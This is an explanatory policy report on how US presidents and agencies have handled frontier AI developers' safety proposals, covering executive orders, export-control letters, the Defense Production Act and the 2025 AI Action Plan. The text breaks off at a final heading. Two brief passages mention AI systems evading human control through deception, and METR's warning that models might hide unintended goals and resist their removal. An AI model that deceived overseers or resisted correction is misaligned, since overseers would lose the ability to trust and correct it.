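# How the US executive branch responds to safety proposals from AI developers

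## What can the executive branch do about AI safety, and how do company proposals reach it?

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of American companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these frontier developers have regularly proposed safety measures to the US government, from federal testing of new models to a power to block dangerous ones. Congress has created no licensing system for frontier models, so the response has come mostly from the executive branch, which includes the president, the White House staff and the federal departments.

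The executive branch can direct its own agencies, choose what it buys and control much of what leaves the country, but it has no general power to decide whether an American company may release a model to Americans. That limit, and the ways officials have found to work around it, have shaped much of AI policy since 2023.

### The bodies that matter

The president sets the direction and signs executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. Several White House offices turn that direction into policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on technology, and the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber defence. The Office of Management and Budget oversees agency spending, so it can look for grant money to fund a safety project.

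The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the government's AI testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has since been renamed again. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in government. It leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also signs voluntary agreements with developers, but it cannot order them to hand over a model.

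Treasury's role is newer. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on frontier models. It gave Treasury the lead on a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. The most consequential technical job went to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service. Its director decides how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role there, although developers deal most with its testing centre.

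The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War) matters mainly as a customer. It can write conditions into its contracts and label a supplier a security risk.

### Orders, agreements and contracts

An executive order binds agencies but not companies. In his June 2026 order, Trump told officials to design a "voluntary framework" through which a developer could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Developers can legally decline to take part. An order also doesn't provide funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for its new clearinghouse.

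Executive orders are also easy to undo, because a president can revoke one by signing another. President Biden signed a broad AI safety order on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

NIST's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service noted two weaknesses: the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests, and they left out some frontier developers. No statute backs voluntary agreements like these, so a developer can stop cooperating or a new administration can stop testing.

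According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a leading firm has reason to sign because helping to run a voluntary scheme gives it some of the state's legitimacy and a hand in writing the rules, while smaller competitors struggle to get in. Companies may also sign out of fear. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. This is an inference about motive from a critic of the administration, but the timing makes it reasonable.

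Through procurement, the government can ask almost anything of a supplier, but only if the supplier wants its business. In principle an agency could refuse to buy any model that had not passed an independent evaluation. In the best-known case so far, however, the government put pressure on a developer that wanted to limit how its models were used. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic objected to fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk". By the Al Habtoor Research Centre's account, that label effectively bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, so the company stands to lose much more than one contract. Officials can rewrite purchasing terms whenever a contract comes up, but a formal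 designation is harder to remove, and Anthropic has had to fight this one in court.

### Export controls

Export controls are the strongest of these instruments. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for sending sensitive items abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as exporting it to that person's country, which the rules call a "deemed export". The government normally makes such rules in public, after inviting comments, but BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

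On June 12, 2026, Commerce used an export-control order against a model for the first time. It told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal basis plausible but unsettled. The difficulty is determining what counts as an export.

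Sending a model's weights abroad looks like an ordinary export of technology, because the weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model and anyone who has them can run a copy. A person who uses a model over the internet sends questions and gets answers but never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the export rules fit this kind of use badly. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its controls, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not "release" it. Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. But the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct that too. The letter's legal basis was also odd,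 since it cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries but applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

Rozenshtein also raised the theory that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build, say, a cyberweapon. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that Commerce directed its letter at the models, not at particular answers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. On balance, the government has a strong legal case for controlling chips, a fairly strong one for weights, and a weak one for ordinary use of a running model.

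The Commerce Department can withdraw a letter as easily as it can send one. Within about two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes him as finding "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners. When he later lifted the controls, he listed promises that Anthropic had made in return, such as coordinating with the government on future models. The two sides had settled these terms in private, and Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that this left the next company without guidance.

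Treasury's sanctions, which already cover some cloud services for Russia, could conceivably be a substitute. But the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and according to the Harvard essay this route is even shakier.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president steer private industry for national defence. He can make companies put government contracts ahead of other orders, and he can offer loans and purchases to expand production. The Act is useful for AI safety because it also lets him obtain from "any person" the information he judges necessary to administer it. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Act to make frontier developers report to the government.

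This power only compels disclosure, so a company that reports a dangerous capability may still release the model. The public learns little because the law keeps most of the information confidential. The maximum fine for refusing to disclose is $10,000 (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026), which is trivial for a frontier developer. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would raise the maximum to $100,000.

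The Act also depends on Congress, which has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950 and let them lapse in October and November 2025. Most of them were due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap law, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the date to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported the law's signing in early September. A reporting duty that rests on this Act can therefore end if a president revokes the order or if Congress fails to renew the Act in time.

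### Why a mandatory licence needs Congress

A mandatory licence would forbid a company to release a model, at home or abroad, until the government approved it. None of the instruments above does that. An agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, and under the major questions doctrine it needs clear authorisation from Congress before it takes a step of vast economic or political significance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the doctrine bars an agency from approving frontier models without a new statute, even though they regard licensing as sound policy. They allow that emergency powers might cover a true emergency.

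The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines before sale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, all under statutes that define what they may approve. Nothing similar exists for AI models. Under section 3(c) of Trump's June 2026 order, the order expressly cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence. Just Security observes that Trump could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

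The Center for American Progress argues that the export letter, the request to OpenAI and a framework that officials finished in August 2026 but kept secret amount to de facto licensing, in which companies need government consent even though no law requires a licence. A commentator on the political right reached much the same view in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The difference from a real licence still matters to a developer. A statute would normally set out criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, whereas a company facing an informal request has to guess what will satisfy officials.

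### How proposals reach officials

The most formal channel is a request for information. An agency publishes a list of questions, and anyone may answer. The agency usually posts the replies, but officials have no duty to follow the advice. The White House gathered ideas for its 2025 AI Action Plan this way.

Developers also publish blueprints, which are policy papers written as much for journalists and Congress as for the White House. OpenAI released a nine-page paper on governing frontier AI the day Trump signed the June order. Also in June, days before Commerce sent its June 12 letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism.

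Registered lobbying leaves a less detailed record. Companies must file quarterly reports that list their spending, the subjects they raised and the agencies they contacted, but not what they asked for. The law counts someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their time working for a client, so a chief executive who occasionally calls a cabinet secretary does not have to register.

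Sometimes developers help write the policy. Trump's order directed agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers" and named no other group, such as independent testers or universities. Press reports cited by Just Security suggest that industry had already shaped the order itself, with officials cutting the planned government access period from 90 days to 30 to placate the companies.

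Company executives also speak directly to senior officials. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about his company's research on weaknesses in Fable 5, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. The ban followed within days. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so its motives can be hard to judge. Some executives can speak to the president himself, by telephone or in person. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis sat with Trump at a G7 meeting in France on June 17, 2026. These conversations may be the most effective channel for company proposals, though they leave the least evidence.

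### Sorting the proposals and grading the outcomes

Safety proposals fall into six kinds, and the executive branch is much better equipped for some than for others.

| Kind of proposal | What a developer asks for | What the executive branch can use without a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Federal experts examine models for dangerous capabilities before release | Voluntary agreements |
| Transparency | Developers disclose safety plans, test results and accidents | Defense Production Act for reports to government; purchasing terms for wider disclosure |
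| Security | Government and developers protect models from theft and networks from attack | Orders to agencies; voluntary cooperation with companies |
| Limits on chip exports | Government keeps advanced AI chips from rivals, above all China | Export controls |
| Power to block releases | Government can stop a model that presents unacceptable risks | No general power; export controls as a contested substitute |
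| Slowing down | Government paces or pauses the development of stronger models | No general power over development at home |

Five grades describe what happened to a proposal, but not why. Officials may have their own reasons for doing what a company asked, or they may be responding to combined pressure from several companies and a foreign crisis. To compare the grades, suppose a developer asks the Commerce Department to hire 50 scientists and test whether each new frontier model could help someone make biological weapons.

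- *Adopted as asked*: the government does what the company proposed, in substance. Commerce hires the 50 scientists and tests every model.
- *Adopted in weaker form*: the government takes up the idea but narrows it or removes its force. Commerce hires ten scientists, who test only the models that companies volunteer.
- *Done by other means*: the government reaches the same end with a different instrument or agency. Commerce hires nobody, but the Energy Department's laboratories start testing every model.
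- *Not taken up*: the government does nothing that meets the request. Commerce thanks the company for its letter, and no testing begins.
- *Reversed*: the government withdraws a measure that met the request, whether or not the company's request had prompted it. Commerce tests models for a year, and then a new secretary closes the programme.

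## What happened to earlier safety measures when the presidency changed?

The first federal safety measures for frontier models were company promises. On July 21, 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share with governments and one another what they learned about managing risks. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, help outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish their systems' capabilities and limits.

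It is hard to tell which commitments officials proposed and which the companies did. Officials wrote in the fact sheet that they had "secured" the commitments, but also that the companies had "chosen to undertake" them. In May the president and vice president had met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House then held a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. Nobody could penalise a company for breaking its commitments. Officials also announced in the fact sheet that Biden was preparing an executive order.

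### The reporting duty of October 2023

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. In section 4.2, he gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This reporting was frontier developers' main duty under the order. Most of the order's hundred-odd pages covered other subjects, such as civil rights, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI.

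The order defined this as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

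Officials can't easily measure such dangers before a model exists, so the interim reporting rules were based on computing power. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Such a cluster, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

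A developer had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results.

Biden's executive order required companies to report what they were doing about two of their July promises, on testing and security. Their promise to publish reports for the public remained voluntary. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication. Section 4.2 of the order did not expressly require them to fix the weaknesses they reported.

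### The rule that Commerce didn't finish

On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. It did not propose a permanent system until September (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would notify BIS, the department's export-control bureau, of any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS could also ask about matters beyond the topics listed in the proposal.

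The department based the rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which gives the president the power to gather information. It argued that defence contractors would soon build frontier models into equipment and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know which models existed, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could tamper with them. It said the government also needed to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

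*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts critics' reply that Congress wrote the Act for present crises, whereas Biden was trying to prevent future ones. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, conceded that the use was new. Earlier surveys under section 705 had mostly been one-time studies of an industry, including one of AI in 1994, while this one would continue indefinitely. But he found nothing in the Act that prohibits a continuing survey, and noted that Congress had expanded the definition of "national defense" to include energy and critical infrastructure. Bullock has the better case on the statute's wording, at least for a requirement that only compels disclosure. No court ruled on the question, because nobody sued before Trump revoked the order.

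Comments on the U.S. Department of Commerce's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), closed on October 11, 2024, leaving the department about three months to finalise it before the inauguration. Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the draft, and the policy tracker AGORA lists it as proposed and never finalised.

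### Who wanted the order gone?

The leading developers did not publicly ask for an end to mandatory reporting. Bullock read the comments AI companies filed on the draft rule and found that none objected to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, some changes to definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI went further, asking BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to limit its use of that information.

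Business groups complained more about the workload. SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55 Establishing Reporting Requirements* (2024), from the software industry's trade association, endorsed the balance Biden had tried to strike but called quarterly reports a significant burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) presented its suggestions as support for the department's effort.

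These letters are decent evidence that the developers could accept the reporting duty, but weaker evidence that they liked the whole order. The letters dealt with only one section, companies have reason to be polite to their regulator, and the largest developers had already promised to share similar information. A company might also have privately asked Trump's team to revoke the order.

The public opposition was mainly political and ideological. Prominent Republicans attacked the use of the Defense Production Act soon after Biden signed the order, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued in its comment that presidents should use an emergency statute only in emergencies. Trump had campaigned on a promise to revoke the order, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). After he did so, The Washington Times (2025) quoted Bob Gourley, a former technology chief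 of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who was pleased to see the work of "AI doomers" undone. The newspaper also reported praise from industry, but that doesn't show that a frontier developer had requested the change.

### The two orders of January 2025

On January 20, Trump revoked Biden's AI order and 77 other executive actions through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He gave no reason specific to AI. In the introduction, he criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation. He also told two White House policy councils to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders.

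Trump gave his reasons three days later in *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wrote that existing AI policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The accompanying fact sheet, which DLA Piper quotes, called Biden's order "dangerous" and its requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". Trump told his advisers to review every action taken under the 2023 order and identify those that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He told agencies to then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and to grant any exemptions they could in the meantime. He also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.

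Neither reason fits the reporting duty very well. Commerce had estimated that complying with its rule would take all the companies combined 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs. It expected the rule to reach at most 15 companies, all well resourced, and noted that the computing threshold was above virtually every model then in use. An agency has an incentive to estimate low, and the trade groups expected more work. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be small beside the cost of training a frontier model. The complaint about ideology better fits Biden's provisions on equity and discrimination, none of which were in section 4.2. Trump revoked the whole order, so the reporting duty ended along with provisions that his supporters disliked much more.

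### What fell, what lapsed and what survived

Trump's revocation of Biden's order immediately ended its instructions to agencies, including the one to collect reports from developers. Commerce's draft rule, which was not yet binding, lapsed because the order it was written to carry out no longer existed. Two White House memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI initially stayed in force, but Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise them.

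Finished rules were harder to remove. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), written in the weeks after the revocation, found many of the rules Biden had called for still in place while agencies took the steps needed to rescind them. Measures with a separate legal basis were also harder to remove. For example, the January 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports had still not been formally repealed after Commerce stopped enforcing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Commerce had completed the reporting rule in 2024, the new administration would probably have needed a formal process to repeal it.

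Commerce also kept its authority to run industrial surveys, which it had received through a 2012 order that Trump left in place. It could in principle send frontier developers another mandatory survey, but it no longer had a president's instruction to do so.

Measures that imposed no requirements survived best. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems, predates Biden's order, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as still in effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says it survived because it is "a standard, not a rule". The government's AI testing centre, which the Biden administration set up the day after Biden signed the order, also continued under a new name.

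The companies' July 2023 commitments outlasted the order because they were the companies' own promises, made three months before Biden signed it, and a president can't revoke someone else's promise. The testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did need a willing government, since federal scientists had to do some of the work. But the agreements rested on NIST's general authority to work with industry on voluntary standards, and both sides had reasons to continue. The companies got expert help with classified or sensitive risks, and the government saw powerful models early without having to impose requirements. The Trump administration signed more such agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026.

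The voluntary commitments survived, but that alone doesn't make them effective. Bullock quotes critics who called them "vague" and full of "wiggle room", and he points out that they let a company decide what to share and when. The 2023 reporting duty would have let the government choose the questions.

Mandatory reporting is graded *reversed* on the five-grade scale, although the public record contains more evidence of developers accepting the requirement than requesting it. Anthropic's proposal for twice-yearly reports is graded *not taken up* because no final rule was ever issued that could have included it.

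### Did the 2026 order bring the duty back?

Judging by its text in the Federal Register, the order on frontier models that Trump signed in June 2026 resembles the abolished measures much less closely than some commentators suggested. They saw the order as a reversal, and PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, called the new process "a voluntary version of almost exactly what was abolished".

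| | 2023 reporting duty | 2026 early-access process |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Trigger | Computing power used in training | Cyber capabilities, measured against a classified threshold |
| What the government receives | Information, including the company's test results | Access to the model itself |
| Timing | Continuing, from the planning stage | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
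| Dangers covered | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Lead bodies | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| Power to block release | None | None |

Section 4.2 of Biden's order required developers to report to the government, on a schedule unrelated to release dates, and created no government review of finished models. The 2026 process therefore can't be a voluntary version of an earlier mandatory review. PPC Land's comparison depends on a common misreading of the order, which it describes as requiring developers to conduct safety tests and share the results before public release.

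Biden's and Trump's orders apply to different models, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that gives excellent help with biological weapons but is mediocre at hacking. Biden's order would have required the developer to report its plans, security and test results. Under Trump's order, the model falls outside the process. Now suppose another company uses a tenth of that computing power to train a model that is remarkably good at hacking. That model would have fallen below the 2023 reporting threshold, but in 2026 the NSA could designate it a covered frontier model if the company chose to submit it to the process.

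Trump went further than Biden had in one respect, by giving officials access to models so that they could run new tests. Under Biden's reporting duty, officials had to rely on the tests that the company ran. The 2026 process therefore has more in common with the voluntary testing agreements, which Trump left in place, than with the reporting duty he revoked.

The 2026 order can still be seen as a partial revival of Biden's policy. Biden named cyberattacks among the dangers in 2023, and both presidents accepted that the government should learn about certain capabilities before they spread widely. Trump conceded in the order that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", though he also took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of his predecessor. He hasn't restored any federal duty to tell the government about a dangerous model.

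## Which developer recommendations did the 2025 AI Action Plan take up?

President Trump ordered an AI action plan in January 2025, and his advisers began work on it by asking the public for ideas. On February 6, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) through the National Science Foundation. Anyone could send up to 15 pages by March 15. Officials suggested topics ranging from energy to export controls, cybersecurity and "technical and safety standards", but they had already decided that the plan should sustain American dominance in AI and spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements".

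NITRD, the federal research office that collected the replies, counted 10,068. The White House announced their publication in April in *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025). Most had little to do with frontier safety. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to sort them and reports in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) that about 93% came from individuals and 721 came from organisations. Nearly all of the individuals wrote about copyright, usually briefly and angrily.

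On July 23, the White House released the resulting plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The text, which the policy tracker AGORA reproduces in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), consists mostly of "recommended policy actions" for particular agencies. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that the plan is advisory and has no force of law. When the plan adopts a developer's request, the White House is therefore recommending an action that an agency still has to carry out.

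### What the three developers asked for

Anthropic (2025) wrote first, sending a ten-page letter on March 6. The company predicted that AI systems able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and made requests in six areas.

The first recommendation was national security testing. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, and to have NIST develop tests with developers and the intelligence agencies. It reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was getting better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It also found that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, answered most questions about making such weapons even when the questioner was plainly malicious. Anthropic thought developers should be required to test their models if evidence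 of critical national security risks emerged. It did not call for that requirement yet, because the government first needed the means to gather the evidence.

On export controls, Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia introduced for sale to China. It also wanted more money for enforcement and a lower limit on orders exempt from review. The rule at the time let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence.

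Anthropic's longest list of safety requests concerned security at AI developers. The company wanted intelligence agencies to share warnings with developers, faster security clearances for developers' staff, and NIST standards for protecting the computers that train and run models. The theft of a single frontier model could badly damage the export controls, because the thief would get the benefit of all the chips used to train it. Anthropic's remaining recommendations covered energy (50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027), wider use of AI by federal employees, and better statistics on AI's economic effects.

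In its letter of March 13, OpenAI (2025) proposed that developers work with federal experts on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and share what they learned about risks. In return, developers would get classified threat intelligence, easier access to government contracts and protection from state laws on frontier model security. The Commerce Department would run the arrangement as a single "front door" for the industry, perhaps by reimagining the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override the state laws.

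In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), sent the same day, Google complained that AI policy had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". But it still wanted Commerce and NIST to create voluntary tests for major risks, because the government knows things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies don't. It also proposed "home government" testing, under which other countries would accept the results of tests a developer had done with its own government. Like OpenAI, it wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. It also urged the government to oppose disclosure rules broad enough to expose trade secrets or help people get around a model's safeguards.

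None of the three said much about AI systems that cause harm without a malicious user. Commenting on a copy of Anthropic's announcement, a reader of the online forum LessWrong objected that the company had covered misuse and the race with China but "nothing about accident/systematic risks". The criticism is nearly right. Anthropic did ask for a study of the security needed to keep control of "highly agentic models", meaning models that act largely on their own, but this was the last of eight bullet points on laboratory security, and Anthropic didn't explain the danger there. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, was much plainer. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) warned that AI systems would plausibly acquire unintended goals, hide them and resist attempts to remove them.

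### The requests beside the plan

The grades below apply to what the White House recommended in July 2025, except for the H20, where it had already acted.

| Request | Who asked | What the plan recommends | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal experts test frontier models for national security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | The testing centre, by then called CAISI, evaluates them "in partnership with frontier AI developers" | Adopted as asked |
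| Government keeps the AI Safety Institute | Anthropic; OpenAI suggested remaking it | The centre, under its new name, leads the evaluations | Adopted as asked |
| Officials check foreign models for back doors | OpenAI | CAISI assesses adversaries' systems, including "the possibility of backdoors" | Adopted as asked |
| Intelligence agencies give priority to foreign AI development | Anthropic | Agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence" on foreign frontier projects | Adopted as asked |
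| Government shares threat intelligence with developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Homeland Security sets up a sharing centre for critical infrastructure; agencies help developers resist hackers and insiders | Adopted in weaker form |
| NIST writes security standards for AI computing clusters | Anthropic | Agencies write standards for "high-security AI data centers" that serve the military and intelligence agencies | Adopted in weaker form |
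| More resources for export enforcement | Anthropic, Google | Commerce starts a new enforcement effort with intelligence officials; no budget | Adopted in weaker form |
| Partnerships develop security mechanisms built into chips | OpenAI | Officials "explore" using chips' location-verification features | Adopted in weaker form |
| Relief from state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Google | Agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money | Adopted in weaker form |
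| Officials study how to keep control of highly agentic models | Anthropic | The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, leads a programme on understanding and controlling AI | Done by other means |
| Testing becomes a duty if critical risks emerge | Anthropic | No duty | Not taken up |
| Federal purchasing rewards better security | Anthropic | Purchasing rules require models free from "ideological bias" | Not taken up |
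| Faster security clearances | Anthropic, OpenAI | Nothing | Not taken up |
| Export limits on some model weights | Anthropic | No limits; support for models that anyone can download | Not taken up |
| Companies share more about their testing and security | Anthropic | Nothing | Not taken up |
| Other countries accept a home government's tests | Google | Nothing | Not taken up |
| Controls on the H20 chip | Anthropic | Nothing; officials had just decided to allow sales again | Reversed |

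All four requests that the White House adopted as asked assign work to the government. Developers can cooperate with the government's tests, but they don't have to run any themselves or disclose results. Anthropic's proposal to reward security through government purchasing would have put some pressure on companies, but the White House proposed using purchasing to police models' political slant instead.

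Some of the plan's recommendations closely resemble developers' proposals in wording but differ in substance. For example, Anthropic wanted NIST to write standards that would help protect developers' commercial data centres from foreign hackers trying to steal the weights of unreleased models. The plan's standards are for data centres that handle military and intelligence work, so they would help protect a commercial data centre only if its owner chose to follow them.

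The plan also contains safety measures that none of the three developers requested. One of the strictest would require any institution with federal research funding to buy made-to-order DNA from suppliers that check both the genetic sequence and the customer. The government would enforce this instead of "relying on voluntary attestation". The plan also has a section on interpretability research, the effort to understand how a model produces its answers, which the developers hadn't requested either.

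### Two readings of the same plan

On the day of the release, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations "reflect" its March letter, and it praised the role for CAISI and the research on interpretability and control. But it "would have liked to see the report do more" on transparency, and it wanted leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and on how they manage catastrophic risks. It also objected to the H20 decision, arguing that the chip's memory made it unusually good at running models and that no Chinese-made chip could match it on that measure.

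Anthropic somewhat overstated how many of its recommendations the plan adopted. It credited the White House with asking the Office of Management and Budget to address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to government use of AI. That phrase comes from Anthropic's own letter, and the plan gives the budget office narrower tasks, such as helping with a toolbox for buying AI models. Anthropic's complaint about transparency also needs qualification. In March it had asked the administration only to "encourage" companies to share more information, but by July it was promoting a framework with requirements.

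In the plan, officials defended the administration's approach by arguing that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". They left room to go further, recommending that regulators explore, over time, how to use evaluations when they apply existing laws to AI. On this view, the government should learn to measure the dangers before it decides what to require. Anthropic had made much the same argument about mandatory testing. The argument is weaker against a reporting requirement, because information from the companies is one of the main things officials would need in order to learn.

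In an October 2025 reply to a later OSTP request for comments, OpenAI said it "was pleased" that the plan recognised how critical AI is to the national interest. Some people who worry about AI risk were relieved. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* called it "surprisingly encouraging" compared with what many had feared. The article also pointed out that the evaluations would be useful only if companies took part, that nobody knew how much money would go to interpretability, and that officials had avoided the subject of artificial general intelligence. One interviewee thought officials had missed an opportunity to discuss losing control of AI.

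### What agencies did next

When Trump launched the plan, he signed three executive orders to carry out parts of it. According to IAPP, they dealt with "woke AI" in government, data centre permits and exports of American AI. Unlike the plan, the orders were binding on federal agencies. None covered model testing or laboratory security, so those recommendations depended on agencies acting with their existing authority and budgets.

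Testing went ahead under the centre's voluntary agreements, which grew to include three more developers in May 2026. This broadly matches what the White House recommended and what all three developers wanted. But Trump's order of June 2026 gave the main technical job on cyber capabilities to the National Security Agency, so the centre didn't keep the lead in every area.

The White House took up the sharing of threat information less directly. It had recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under Homeland Security, similar to the bodies through which banks and power companies warn each other about attacks. This resembled Anthropic's request, since the company had named such centres as a model. The closest measure in Trump's June 2026 order was the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. The two ideas overlap, but the clearinghouse is meant to protect software in general,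 whereas Anthropic had wanted a channel through which intelligence agencies could warn developers about people trying to steal from them.

### Why matching words don't prove influence

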